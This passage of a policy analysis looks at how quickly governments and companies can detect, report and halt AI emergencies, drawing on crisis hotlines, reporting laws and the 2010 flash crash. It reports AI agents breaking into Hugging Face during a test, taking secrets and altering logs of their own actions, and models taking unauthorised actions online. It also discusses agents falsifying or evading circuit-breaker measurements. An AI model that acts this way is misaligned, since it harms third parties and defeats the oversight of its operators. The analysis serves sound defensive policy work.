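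Response time is the sum of its stages, so an hour saved at any stage shortens it equally. Detection matters more in the first case only because it takes longer. It may also be harder to shorten. Cutting detection from ten days to five could require new monitoring across thousands of networks, while cutting consultation from a day to half a day might require only a phone number and an agreement about who answers it. However, no response can begin until someone notices the event, whereas some action can go ahead during consultation.

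Slow detection also makes slow consultation more dangerous. Suppose the harm window in the hospital case is eleven and a half days. If the hospital notices after ten days, 36 hours remain. Assessment and action take 24 of those hours, so the two governments have to consult in less than 12. If the hospital notices after five days, they have almost five and a half days to consult. Better detection can therefore help slow diplomats more than a faster telephone line would, though they need the faster line more where detection stays poor.

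The blackout example assumes that investigators can trace the cause in two hours, which may be optimistic. Everyone will notice a blackout, but they may not know that an AI system caused it, let alone whose system it was. If attribution takes nine days, roughly the time between the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face and the link to OpenAI, it takes much longer than the day of consultation. Consultation is the largest delay only when people quickly notice an event and trace its source.

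### Faster detection and false alarms

Raising the alarm on weaker evidence is the obvious way to notice emergencies sooner, but if real emergencies are rare, most of these alarms will be false. Somebody has to check each one, so too many would use up the time that faster detection was meant to save.

In the July attack, the agents' early probes each looked too minor to justify escalation, according to Lee. Hugging Face could have caught them by lowering its threshold, but it would also have flagged a great deal of harmless activity. The company already had stronger evidence than any single probe. Drawing on the company's own account, noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody put them together in time. Combining weak signals can speed up detection with fewer false alarms than reacting to each one.

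Companies can also get around this problem with decoys, such as a fake password that no employee has any reason to use. An attempt to use it is very probably an attack. Lee recommends using decoys widely because AI agents have trouble telling them from the real thing. More capable agents may be better at spotting them.

Machines can also do much of the checking. In Anthropic's larger search, a first pass flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million records, about 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed those, which no human team could have done in a reasonable time, and arrived at the four known incidents. Anthropic could wait for the second pass because it was searching old records, but during an emergency that pass would have to keep up with the event.

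How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response they trigger. A company that pauses a test for half an hour loses some computing time, but accusing another government of an attack is much harder to take back. A low threshold therefore makes sense for investigating or pausing something, even where it would be reckless for a stronger response.

### When a foreign government sees the signs first

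Detection can depend on diplomacy, although the comparison so far has treated diplomacy as a step that begins only after detection ends. The government of the country where an AI system runs may be the last to notice what the system is doing. If the victims are abroad, their government may see the damage first, and notifying the country where the system runs is then part of detection.

Let $d_h$ be the time the host country would need to notice the event by itself, $d_f$ the time a foreign government needs, and $n$ the time a notification takes to arrive and be understood. The host's detection time is then

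$$d = \min(d_h,\; d_f + n)$$

Suppose the host would take ten days to detect an event on its own, while a foreign government detects it in two days and takes one more to notify the host. The host then learns of the event after three days, which saves seven. Halving the host's own detection time would save only five.

A second observer helps even if it is no better at noticing than the first. Suppose that two governments would each take ten days on average to notice an emergency, and that each one's chance of noticing is constant over time and independent of the other's. On average, the first to notice does so after five days. If the other government takes a day to notify the host, the host learns of the emergency after about five and a half days on average. The gain is smaller if both governments depend on the same signs, since they will tend to miss the same events.

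Outsiders often see things that the people in charge of a system miss. In about a third of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told the victim. The victims of break-ins by Anthropic's models learned of them from Anthropic, which had started looking only because OpenAI had published a notice about an incident involving its own models. The break-ins had gone unnoticed since April and came to light within three days of OpenAI's notice.

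The July attack also shows that a warning has to include clues to the source and reach somebody who can recognise them. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but the report alone was not enough to identify the source, and OpenAI did not know that it was responsible until 20 July. One of the clues that linked the two cases was the network name of an OpenAI server that the agents had used, which Hugging Face had found in its investigation. When two countries are involved, the person who can recognise such a clue may well work for a company in the other country.

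In one early case, a government body spotted trouble with a foreign company's model. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute was unusually well placed to notice because it was running the test and had deliberately given the model internet access. A government that saw only the effects of an attack would know much less. It might also hesitate to share what it knew, for fear of revealing how it found out, and the host might not believe it.

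When detection is slow, a notification can be useful even if it is slow too. In the example with ten days and two days, the host finds out sooner as long as the notification takes less than eight days. Even if the message spent a week going through ministries, the host would find out a day earlier than it would have on its own.

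## How long governments take to notify and consult

Premise 2, that governments take days to notify and consult each other, is true of many past crises, but sending messages rarely caused most of the delay. A telephone call connects in seconds. Governments lose time deciding whether to call and what to say, and then the other side must decide whether to pick up and how to answer.

### From a company to a foreign government

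Suppose an AI system belonging to a company in California gets into the control software of a port in China. The company first has to decide whether the incident is worth reporting. Its engineers need time to establish what the system did, and this technical delay is part of the assessment time, $a$. Its lawyers then ask whether the law requires a report and what the company would be admitting by making one. This legal delay can easily take longer than the technical one.

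The company then tells an authority in its own country. Sending the report takes minutes, but the authority may have no role in foreign policy. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass it on to the federal government, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

Once Washington knows, officials have to decide whether to warn Beijing. Part of this delay is legal, because someone has to clear any secret intelligence before sharing it with a foreign government. The larger part is probably political. A warning may embarrass a leading company, reveal what its newest model can do or invite a demand for compensation. The Soviet government had similar reasons for silence after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and better communications equipment would not have made it announce the accident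 sooner. The announcement came nearly three days after the explosion, when monitors in Sweden had already detected the radiation.

Delivering the message is a technical matter, unless the line has rules that slow it down, such as the 48 hours' notice required for a call on the Defense Telephone Link. Chinese officials then have to find out who is responsible for the port, check the warning with them and agree on a reply. Checking the warning is also technical, but agreeing on a reply is mostly political, because anything the officials say may commit their government.

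A notification is complete once somebody in Beijing has read and understood the warning, but consultation often takes several more exchanges. Notification could therefore take an hour, and the consultation that follows could take a week.

Companies can sometimes avoid most of these steps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. A company in that position can tell the foreign agency directly, and the agency can fix the weakness without involving either foreign ministry. An American company might hesitate to tell a Chinese port about a similar breach, because it would be giving a rival government the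 details of a security failure.

### What the law requires

The table gives the main legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents, with rules on health and nuclear accidents for comparison.

| Rule | Who has to tell whom | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Company tells a national authority | Company becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents |
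| EU code of practice, for general-purpose models | Company tells the EU's AI Office | Company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, if lives are in imminent danger | Developer tells a suitable authority, such as the police | Developer discovers the danger | 24 hours |
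| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer tells the state | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| International Health Regulations | Government tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | Government has assessed the event | 24 hours |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Government tells the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | An accident threatens to spread radiation across a border | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
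| US rules for nuclear power plants | Operator tells state and local authorities | Operator declares an emergency | 15 minutes |

The code of practice binds only companies that sign it. The AI Act's deadlines may also have little effect for some time, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

The deadline for reporting an AI incident runs from when the company becomes aware of it, however long ago it began. If a company takes six months to discover an incident, as Anthropic did with one of its own, then under a 15-day limit it can legally report the incident up to six and a half months after it began.

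The code of practice can allow a further delay, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. With a five-day limit, a report on 25 July would have been on time, two weeks after the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so a company can act much faster than the rules require.

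The AI rules in the table also require companies to report to regulators, but they do not require one country to notify another. The EU comes closest, since national authorities must immediately inform the European Commission of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but that duty does not extend to informing governments outside the EU. A company could therefore meet every EU and California deadline without the Chinese government being notified.

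The health and nuclear treaties require governments to tell outsiders about emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO if the event may concern other countries. If the WHO asks about a suspected outbreak, the government has to answer or at least acknowledge the question within 24 hours, but no such duty exists for AI incidents.

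American nuclear rules require much faster reports. Operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing signs of one, and to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. They can do both within half an hour because they compare instrument readings with emergency levels set in advance. AI companies have few such levels, and it is less clear what instrument would provide the readings. The nuclear rules also concern authorities near the plant, who are on the operator's side. An operator might want more than 15 minutes to deliberate before warning a rival power.

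### Delays in 1962, 2001 and 2023

During the Cuban missile crisis, delivering a letter between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day. On 26 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. His letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9:42 a.m. Washington time. The staff had to translate it, put it into code and send it in parts. The last part arrived in Washington around 9 p.m., more than eleven hours later.

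John F. Kennedy's reply left Washington at 8:05 p.m. the next day, so his government spent about twice as long deciding on an answer as the embassy had spent delivering the letter. The consultation time, $c$, can be split accordingly:

$$c = p + m + q$$

Here $p$ is the time the sender needs to decide on a message, $m$ is the time it takes to deliver, and $q$ is the time the recipient needs to agree on a reply. For simplicity, this assumes the reply arrives at once. A faster line shortens only $m$. In this exchange $m$ was about 11 hours and $q$ about 23, so instant delivery would have saved about a third of the combined 34 hours. The share would be smaller if the total included the time Khrushchev took to write the letter.

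Those 11 hours may still have mattered more than their length suggests. On the morning of 27 October, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter from Khrushchev, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers spent much of the day arguing over which letter to answer. If the first letter had arrived instantly, they would have had almost 24 hours to answer it before the second one came.

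The broadcast also shows that Khrushchev already had a quick way to reach Washington, though a public one. He used the radio again on 28 October to announce that he would withdraw the missiles. The hotline that opened in 1963 let the two governments communicate both quickly and privately.

On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried to telephone Chinese officials, who did not take the calls. The American ambassador saw a Chinese assistant foreign minister that evening, roughly twelve hours after the collision. Technology did not cause the delay, since the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998.

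Officials in Beijing may have refused to talk in order to show their anger. They may also have been waiting for their own armed forces to explain what had happened. Either way, $m$ was close to zero and $q$ was half a day, not counting the eleven days it took to settle the crew's release.

Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia policy, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The countries' senior diplomats met in Munich two weeks later, but their top military officers did not speak until 21 December, ten and a half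 months after the request.

These cases support premise 2, but they are not a fair sample. People are more likely to remember unanswered calls, since a call that clears up a misunderstanding in ten minutes may never become public. The 2001 and 2023 disputes were also about blame for something that had already happened. If an AI system were still attacking both countries, each would have a stronger reason to answer the phone. That reason may not be enough, since Moscow kept quiet about Chernobyl while the reactor was still burning.

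### The UN directory of cyber contacts

A government that wants to report a cyberattack may not know whom to call. In May 2024 the United Nations opened a directory where each country can list a diplomat and a technical expert to contact about serious cyber incidents. More than a hundred countries have joined. Finding the right person in a foreign ministry can take hours, so an up-to-date list could save a lot of time, particularly for small countries with few embassies.

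The UN's disarmament office, which runs the directory, regularly sends the contacts a test message to see whether they reply. The test catches addresses that no longer work and people who have changed jobs. It is a poor guide to how fast a country would respond in an emergency, because confirming receipt requires no decision. A country could pass every test and still take a week to say whether an attack had come from its territory.

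A more informative test would be run unannounced at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and would separately record how long it took to get an acknowledgement, to reach someone who understood the problem, and to get an answer approved by the government. Only the last measures how long consultation takes. The governments that most need to know the results would probably also be the least willing to let a rival run the test.

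### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China took less than a week to agree to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented the idea as a means of communication, not a treaty, and the talks left out American export controls on AI chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The White House announced an agreement late on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day.

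The two sides presumably agreed so quickly because the channel committed them to very little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two terms probably mean the same thing, but a definition would still help an official who has to decide quickly whether a misbehaving coding assistant counts.

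In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let Washington and Beijing warn each other quickly when one of their models was involved in a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what should follow one. The documents also gave no time limit for a reply, so Bessent's speech was the only public indication of how fast the channel would work.

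Bessent's description also leaves a possible gap. If each government uses the channel only to report trouble with its own country's models, the channel will be little help to a government that notices damage at home first and wants to ask whose system caused it. A published rule that either side may ask, with a deadline for acknowledging the question, would cover such cases.

The September agreement promised another exchange on AI in November, and Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance it, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer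 communication about AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel.

The political climate is better than in 2023. The two leaders met in Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China three days earlier. In September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A call about an AI incident would probably be answered today, but it might not be after another crisis like the 2023 balloon incident.

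### What a faster line saves

Suppose Washington needs 12 hours to agree on a warning to Beijing. It can send the warning over a line that requires 48 hours' notice or one that connects immediately. Suppose also that Beijing needs either one day or ten to agree on a reply.

| | Line with 48 hours' notice | Line that connects at once | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing has the warning | 60 hours | 12 hours | 80% |
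| Washington has a reply, if Beijing needs one day | 84 hours | 36 hours | 57% |
| Washington has a reply, if Beijing needs ten days | 300 hours | 252 hours | 16% |

The faster line saves 48 hours in every case, but that matters far more for notification than for consultation. Premise 2 is therefore much weaker for notification. Governments can deliver a warning within minutes if they have a working line and have decided to use it. Consultation between rivals is likely to take days if each reply needs approval from top officials.

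A faster line removes the delays of 1962, when the embassy had to encode and send a long letter in parts. It also removes the notice period on the Defense Telephone Link, a rule that the two armed forces could change without buying any equipment. If the line comes with a current list of contacts, officials don't have to search for the right person. But it does not help a company notice an incident sooner or get its lawyers to approve a report, and it cannot make a government admit to an embarrassing accident or answer a call it wants to ignore.

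Once the line is fast, the 12 hours that Washington spends on the warning become the largest delay before it reaches Beijing. A warning delayed that long could still help during an attack that lasts days, but it would come far too late for one that lasts an hour. Agreeing beforehand on which facts officials may share could shorten the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information. An official could send such information without asking a dozen colleagues first.

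### A call to someone with no authority

The hardest case for a hotline is when a call connects in seconds but the official who answers is not allowed to say anything. China's foreign ministry gave a public example on 24 September, after Bessent said China and the United States had agreed on a line for AI emergencies. When a reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, to confirm this, he pointed to earlier statements on the trade talks and suggested asking the department in charge, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed the channel two days later.

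Guo was speaking at a press conference and may simply have been leaving the news for the end of Xi's visit. But a duty officer on a crisis line with equally narrow instructions would have to give Washington much the same answer. It is also unclear which department is in charge. Bessent negotiated the channel with trade officials, whereas Elmgren and Koh's proposal would give the work to diplomats and China's internet regulator. If the two governments have not settled this before an emergency, the first call may go to an official who has to refer it to another department.

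Such a call is still useful as a notification. An officer who isn't allowed to discuss the technical facts with the caller can still write them down and pass them to people who can disconnect a server. In the port example, that may be enough for the Chinese side to protect its other ports.

The call is much less useful for preventing a conflict. If Beijing asks whether an attack came from an American model and the officer in Washington cannot comment, Beijing learns nothing, because the officer would give the same answer whether the attack was deliberate, accidental or someone else's. Officials under pressure may still take the silence as a sign of guilt. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared rules for warnings and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

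A government could let the officer say a few harmless things without asking anyone. A group of experts appointed by UN member states recommended in 2021 that a government notified of a cyberattack from its territory should acknowledge the notice, and said that doing so would not mean agreeing with its contents. The officer could confirm that the message had arrived, name the technical team looking into it and promise a fuller answer by a certain hour. The other government would then know how long to wait before drawing its own conclusions, although $q$ would be no shorter.

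## Automatic halts and the 2010 flash crash

Some emergencies move too fast for anyone to decide what to do while they are happening. One way to prepare is to decide beforehand and let a machine carry out the decision. A circuit breaker, for example, is a rule that automatically stops an activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit.

Suppose a company's AI agents email its customers. A circuit breaker would automatically cut the agents off once they had sent 1,000 emails in an hour. With a kill switch, an engineer would have to notice the flood and cut them off. A rate limit would hold the agents to at most ten emails a minute, slowing them without stopping them.

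A circuit breaker reduces the assessment ($a$) and decision ($c$) terms in the formula for response time to almost nothing. American stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from financial markets.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

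The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were worried about Greek government debt that day, and many buyers had withdrawn. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm New York time.

At 2:32 a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The report does not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney (2010). The investor used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but the program took about 20 minutes.

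High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold on to what they buy, and at 2:41 they began selling heavily too. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they then traded with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held. This trading increased the original sale, because the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. Those 14 seconds alone added about 2,400 contracts to its target for the next minute.

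By then the standing offers to buy had shrunk to 58 million dollars, and the price had dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Trading firms' own breakers had switched off their systems when prices fell sharply. Their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about, and a significant number of firms stayed out of the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

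The stock market's own circuit breaker did not trigger. It required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 pm.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss.

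### Why five seconds could be enough

The pause stopped trades but not orders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, and that the exchange reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. Buyers had time to come back, and the auction matched their orders with the sellers' at one price. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and it was long enough to interrupt the loop in which trading volume led to more selling.

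The breaker also acted before the harm it was meant to prevent. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software paused trading when a chain of stop orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6 per cent.

Prices might have recovered without the pause, since bargain hunters would eventually have started buying. But the large investor's program kept selling after the pause at 2:45. It had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. The market could absorb the sale once buyers returned.

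A short wait could work because the main problem was a temporary shortage of buyers. It would have helped much less if investors had just learned that the 500 companies were worth less.

### The part played by high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the previous three days, and found that high-frequency traders behaved much as usual. The joint report makes these traders look like a main cause of the crash by describing them as passing contracts around like a hot potato. Among more than 15,000 accounts, Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 as high-frequency traders. The relationship between price changes and what these accounts held did not change significantly while prices were falling, but the pattern did change for slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000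 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

The two accounts are closer than they seem, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of the same research. Traders can also make a crash worse by behaving as they usually do. In the three days before 6 May, high-frequency traders did about 34 per cent of the selling in which the seller accepts a buyer's standing offer, but 55 per cent of it just before price drops. On 6 May they were again quick to sell, but the market had hardly any buyers.

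A monitor that looks for strange behaviour by individual AI agents could miss a crash that thousands of normally behaving agents cause together. The CME's breaker measured the price, so it could react to the combined effect of all the traders.

### The rules since 2010

Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt can happen from 3:25 pm, shortly before the market closes, but a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day at any hour. The exchanges introduced these limits on trial after the flash crash, and the SEC made them permanent in March 2022 with its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

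Individual shares can trade only within a price band, which extends a set percentage above and below the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Regulators have had trouble choosing the limits. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), in 1988 the first halt required a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones, then about 12 per cent. The exchanges later raised the limit to 350 points, but the index had risen so much by October 1997 that this was only 4.5 per cent. That month the limit triggered a half-hour halt, although the market was working reasonably well. The exchanges moved to 10 per cent in 1998, which proved too high in 2010, and then to 7 per cent.

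### Whether halts calm markets

The 7 per cent halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed the limit one second after the market opened. The Working Group, made up of exchanges and advisers from trading firms, concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less after trading resumed. On all four days the index fell further after the halt, but it never reached the 13 per cent limit.

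Critics suspect that circuit breakers can bring on the falls they are supposed to stop, a problem known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of it. In the model, investors dislike being unable to sell during a halt, so some sell early when the price nears the limit that triggers one. Their selling pushes the price closer to the limit and frightens others, which makes a halt more likely. Halts hurt investors who trade to reduce their risks, but they can leave investors better off overall when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

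The researchers also found that between 2013 and 2020, E-mini prices became more volatile as the market neared a halt. This fits the model, though markets tend to be volatile during large falls anyway. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen notes no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts of March 2020, and suggests it would probably have been fine without them.

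Other studies of the same month found evidence to the contrary. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect predicts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. All four halts occurred within ten days during the same crisis, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

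The evidence from China is less favourable. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second limit about three minutes after reopening. The authorities dropped the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

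The small gap between the limits probably made things worse. After the first halt, a further fall of two points would stop trading until the next day, so investors had good reason to sell at once. American regulators had suspected a similar problem in October 1997, when the market hit the second limit 24 minutes after reopening from the first halt. Chen recommends wider limits in markets that are already volatile. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

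Halting parts of a market can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, although the market as a whole never fell far enough for a general halt. Some of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, which made the funds hard to value, and their prices fell far below the value of their holdings. In March 2020 such pauses affected more than 28 per cent of the stocks on the two main American exchanges, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

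The general halts of 2020 were better coordinated. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The CME had no automatic link to the stock market's halt, so its staff manually halted trading when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, so two organisations can evidently coordinate that quickly when both already know what they will do.

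### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital showed what can happen without a breaker. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it started using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server ran an old, disused function and kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. Over 45 minutes Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute, and had to find rescuers within days.

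Knight had people who could have used a kill switch, but they did not know what was wrong. While looking for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found in 2013 that the account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent out orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight measured its positions, but nothing automatically stopped its orders when the positions passed the limit. The exchanges' circuit breakers were a poor substitute because they measured share prices, not how many orders one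 firm was sending.

### What an automatic AI halt would need

An exchange can halt trading because it can measure the price of a product and stop every trade in it. The halt itself destroys nothing, and the exchange can restart trading at a set time. The table shows what the same conditions might mean for a training run, a fleet of agents working for one company, and a cloud region, which is a group of data centres serving many customers.

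| | Training run | Fleet of agents | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Unexpected network connections, results of automatic safety tests | Outside machines contacted, passwords used, money spent | Outgoing traffic, sudden growth in computing use |
| Who can stop it | The company training the model | The company running the model, unless the agents can reach another copy | The cloud provider, in its own data centres only |
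| What a stop may break | Little, apart from lost computing time | Half-finished payments and database changes | Services for hospitals, banks and others |
| How to restart | From a saved copy of the model | After checking what the agents changed | Service by service, with essential ones first |

Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. No number measures how dangerous an AI system is the way prices measure a market's fall. A limit in fixed units can also become outdated, as the 350-point limit did. For instance, a limit on the amount of computing used in training would no longer correspond to the same level of capability once companies learned to get more out of the same amount.

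The best triggers may be events that should never happen. In the July 2026 incident, a rule that stopped the test as soon as any agent reached the internet would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would also have stopped some harmless tests because of configuration mistakes, but stopping a test mostly wastes computing time.

Agents may be able to falsify what a breaker measures, whereas traders cannot easily hide a fall in the S&P 500. The agents in July altered logs of their own actions. A breaker should therefore take its readings from equipment that the agents cannot reach, such as network hardware. Agents that know the limit could also stay just below it, or hurry to finish before the breaker stops them, as investors may sell ahead of a halt. Keeping the limit secret would make this harder, but then the company's customers could not plan for a stop.

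One operator also rarely controls everything. The CME could stop every E-mini trade because the contract trades nowhere else. A company can likewise stop agents that depend on a model on its own servers. If the agents can switch to a rival's model, both companies have to act, and if they run on a model that anyone can download, perhaps nobody can stop them all. A partial halt may even do harm. If one provider cut off a popular model, its customers' software might switch to another provider and overload it, much as the trading firms that withdrew in 2010 left the remaining ones with more orders than they could handle.

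Stopping is safest for a training run, because companies regularly save copies of a model in progress, and most dangerous for a cloud region. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 gave some idea of what happens when millions of computers fail at once. A false alarm that shut down a large region could do more harm than many of the emergencies that automatic halts are meant to stop.

During the five-second pause, the exchange kept accepting orders but carried none of them out. A company could similarly let its agents keep working but hold any action that affects the outside world, such as a payment or a message, until people have inspected it. This would suit an agent that handles invoices better than one that controls a power station, where doing nothing may be dangerous.

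Restarting an AI model safely is harder than restarting a market. In 2010, waiting was enough to help because buyers came back. Waiting fifteen minutes does not change what an AI model tends to do, so a company that restarts it without finding the cause may restart the emergency. The damage is also harder to undo. The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because they had records of both sides, but nobody can undo the theft of a password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes that companies build ways to reverse agents' actions, which could work for bank transfers or bookings, where some institution keeps the records.

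Most existing rules and proposals concern kill switches. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a safe state with a stop button or something similar. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither text makes the stop automatic, though OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts comes closer to an automatic halt.

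The term "circuit breakers" can mislead, because Andy Zou and colleagues also used it in 2024 for a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. The method acts on one model's answers, so it would not stop a fleet of models whose actions are harmless individually but harmful together.

Companies could start by using automatic halts in training runs and tests, where a false alarm does little harm and one operator is in charge. Automatic halts for whole cloud regions look much less promising.

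### Flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which the autonomous weapons of rival states react to each other and escalate a conflict before people can step in. This could happen even if each side's weapons work as designed. Neither side can test how its weapons will interact with the other's, because both keep their designs secret. Exchanges can halt trading when trading programs get into such a spiral, but no authority can halt two rival militaries.

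Market and military halts differ most in whether everyone stops together. A market halt stops all traders alike, but a military that halts its own weapons may leave them exposed to an enemy that carries on. Each side might therefore refuse to install an automatic halt that could trigger on its side alone, even if it would prefer a halt by both to a fight.

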